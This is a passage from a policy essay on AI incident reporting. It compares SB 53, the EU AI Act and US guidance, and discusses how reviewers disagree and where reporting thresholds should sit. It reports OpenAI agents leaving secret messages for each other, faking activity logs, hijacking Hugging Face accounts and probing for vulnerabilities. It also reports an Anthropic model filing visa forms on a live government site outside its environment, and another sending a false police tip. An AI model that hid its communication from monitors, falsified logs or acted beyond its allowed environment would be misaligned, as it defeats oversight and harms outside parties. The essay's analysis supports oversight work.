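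The fourth category is harder to dismiss. According to Pho, an independent report by METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception only during tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so an official could have decided that the exclusion did not apply. The official would then have had to judge whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two careful officials could disagree about that. The spokesperson's statement describes the law's purpose and does not resolve the question.

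Under the EU AI Act, the breach was reportable only if it seriously harmed property or broke a law that protects fundamental rights, for instance by exposing personal data. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report it.

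### A difference between rules or between people

Herbosch and Hennis disagree about one event under one rule, which is the kind of disagreement that kappa measures across many cases. California and Europe differ because they apply different laws. If ten Californian officials all said that the breach was not reportable under SB 53, and ten European officials all said that it was reportable under the AI Act, the officials would agree perfectly within each group and not at all between groups, although nobody had misjudged anything. Bringing the groups into agreement would mean rewriting one of the laws, since training the officials would not help.

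The contrast is also uneven, because California's answer came from an official and the notice to Europe came from the company. A company that is unsure of its duty may notify the authorities to be safe, so the notice does not show that European officials considered the breach a serious incident. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reported that the AI Office has since sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring. These questions about risk management are not a finding that either company failed to report a serious incident. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human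 direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases at all.

OpenAI did not treat every event the same way. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents this as a failure to comply with the rules, but adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have judged the second incident less serious, or it may have read the law differently by then, but the two decisions alone are not enough to tell which.

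Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if the governor had not vetoed it in 2024. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is talking about the rule and does not accuse the officials of misapplying SB 53.

### Twenty visa applications

A second case had much milder consequences. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

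This event fits no category of SB 53, and it is hard to see what serious harm would bring it under the AI Act. It could be an OECD hazard, but only if someone can describe a plausible way for a stray form to lead to an injury or a violation of rights. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident under the US guidance, because the model left the environment it was supposed to work in. But it is unclear whether what the model did was "significant". One reviewer might call 20 filings on a government website significant whatever happened to them. Another might call them trivial because the forms were incomplete and went nowhere. The second reviewer is partly judging the outcome, as people do in experiments on outcome bias, though a form that officials would never process also has less potential for harm.

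Anthropic's report shows that a company may disclose an event that falls below every legal threshold. It does not show how often companies do this, because outsiders cannot count the events a company keeps to itself. A company also cannot report an event until someone notices it. Hoefer describes a false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. If a 15-day limit starts at discovery, a company could meet it and still report more than two months after the event.

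### Severity scores and coder agreement

In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to establish their own criteria and scoring for incident severity. They mention factors that affect severity, such as what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, but they provide no common scale and list "Incident Severity Scores" as future work. They also write that some of their practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, so a company's own scale could determine which practices it follows. Two companies' scores need not mean the same thing, much as the letter D means different things to British and American aviation panels. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists incident information sharing as future work.

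Public databases also need to define what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* describes a collection of "harms or near harms", which is broader than either legal duty. In September 2026, the five latest reports on the database's home page included two about police officers who misused licence-plate readers to track women, and one about software that added a false claim of drug use to a patient's medical record. The police cases would not be control incidents under the US guidance, because people directed the misuse. One of the police cases was based on a news report from October 2022, so a rise in new entries may partly reflect editors adding old events.

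Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that transparency efforts will be unreliable because no standards exist for AI incidents, but they do not measure how often two coders disagree. Two editors could test this directly by independently sorting the same few hundred submissions into harm, near harm and neither, then publishing their agreement on each label. The agreement Danish hospital managers reached when sorting incident reports by type is not a substitute for this test.

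### How low the bar should be

The best argument for a low reporting threshold is that the Hugging Face breach had precursors. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI also describes agents using internal software to communicate in unexpected ways that month, and compromising that software in early July. A duty to report only death, injury or other serious harm would probably not have covered any of these events. It is uncertain whether a report in May would have prevented the breach, since the signs are easier to recognise in hindsight.

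Reports can also help other companies search their own records. Matias and Zhang note that after the breach became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

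A low bar produces many more reports. Suppose developers see 2,000 odd events a year, of which 20 are precursors of something serious. Compare two rules:

| | Precursors reported | Other events reported | Total reports | Share that are precursors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bar | 8 of 20 | 20 of 1,980 | 28 | 29% |
| Low bar | 18 of 20 | 594 of 1,980 | 612 | 3% |

The low bar brings in ten more precursors but adds 584 reports. If each report takes ten hours to review, the extra work comes to 5,840 hours, or about a year's work for three full-time staff. That seems worthwhile if even one of the ten precursors would otherwise have led to a serious breach, but the extra reports are wasted on an office with only one reviewer, who will start to skim.

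Reporting also burdens companies, especially if several authorities want the same facts in different forms. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's article on existing cybersecurity rules, describes how a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. AI developers could soon be in a similar position. Inconsistent reporting is another problem, and a lower reporting threshold makes it worse because people have more room to disagree about what "could plausibly" have happened than about how many people were injured. A company that reports 300 near-misses may be more dangerous than one that reports three, or it may just be more candid.

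Fear of blame could be a bigger problem than the volume of reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report that helps engineers learn what failed can also show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. The risk is real, since California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Voluntary disclosure already has gaps where blame is most likely. Pho reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

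GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some protection in return for early, candid reports, as NASA's scheme does for pilots. If the protection were too broad, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting promptly. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves, and the same approach would ease much of this conflict. An emergency office needs to hear quickly about the few events that may require action, so it can set a high bar for reporting. Researchers looking for patterns need reports of many minor events, but they can wait for them and don't need company names. A low-bar form for the researchers could ask first what the agent did and which controls failed, and then how much harm might have followed. Companies that disagree about the danger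 would then still record the same facts.
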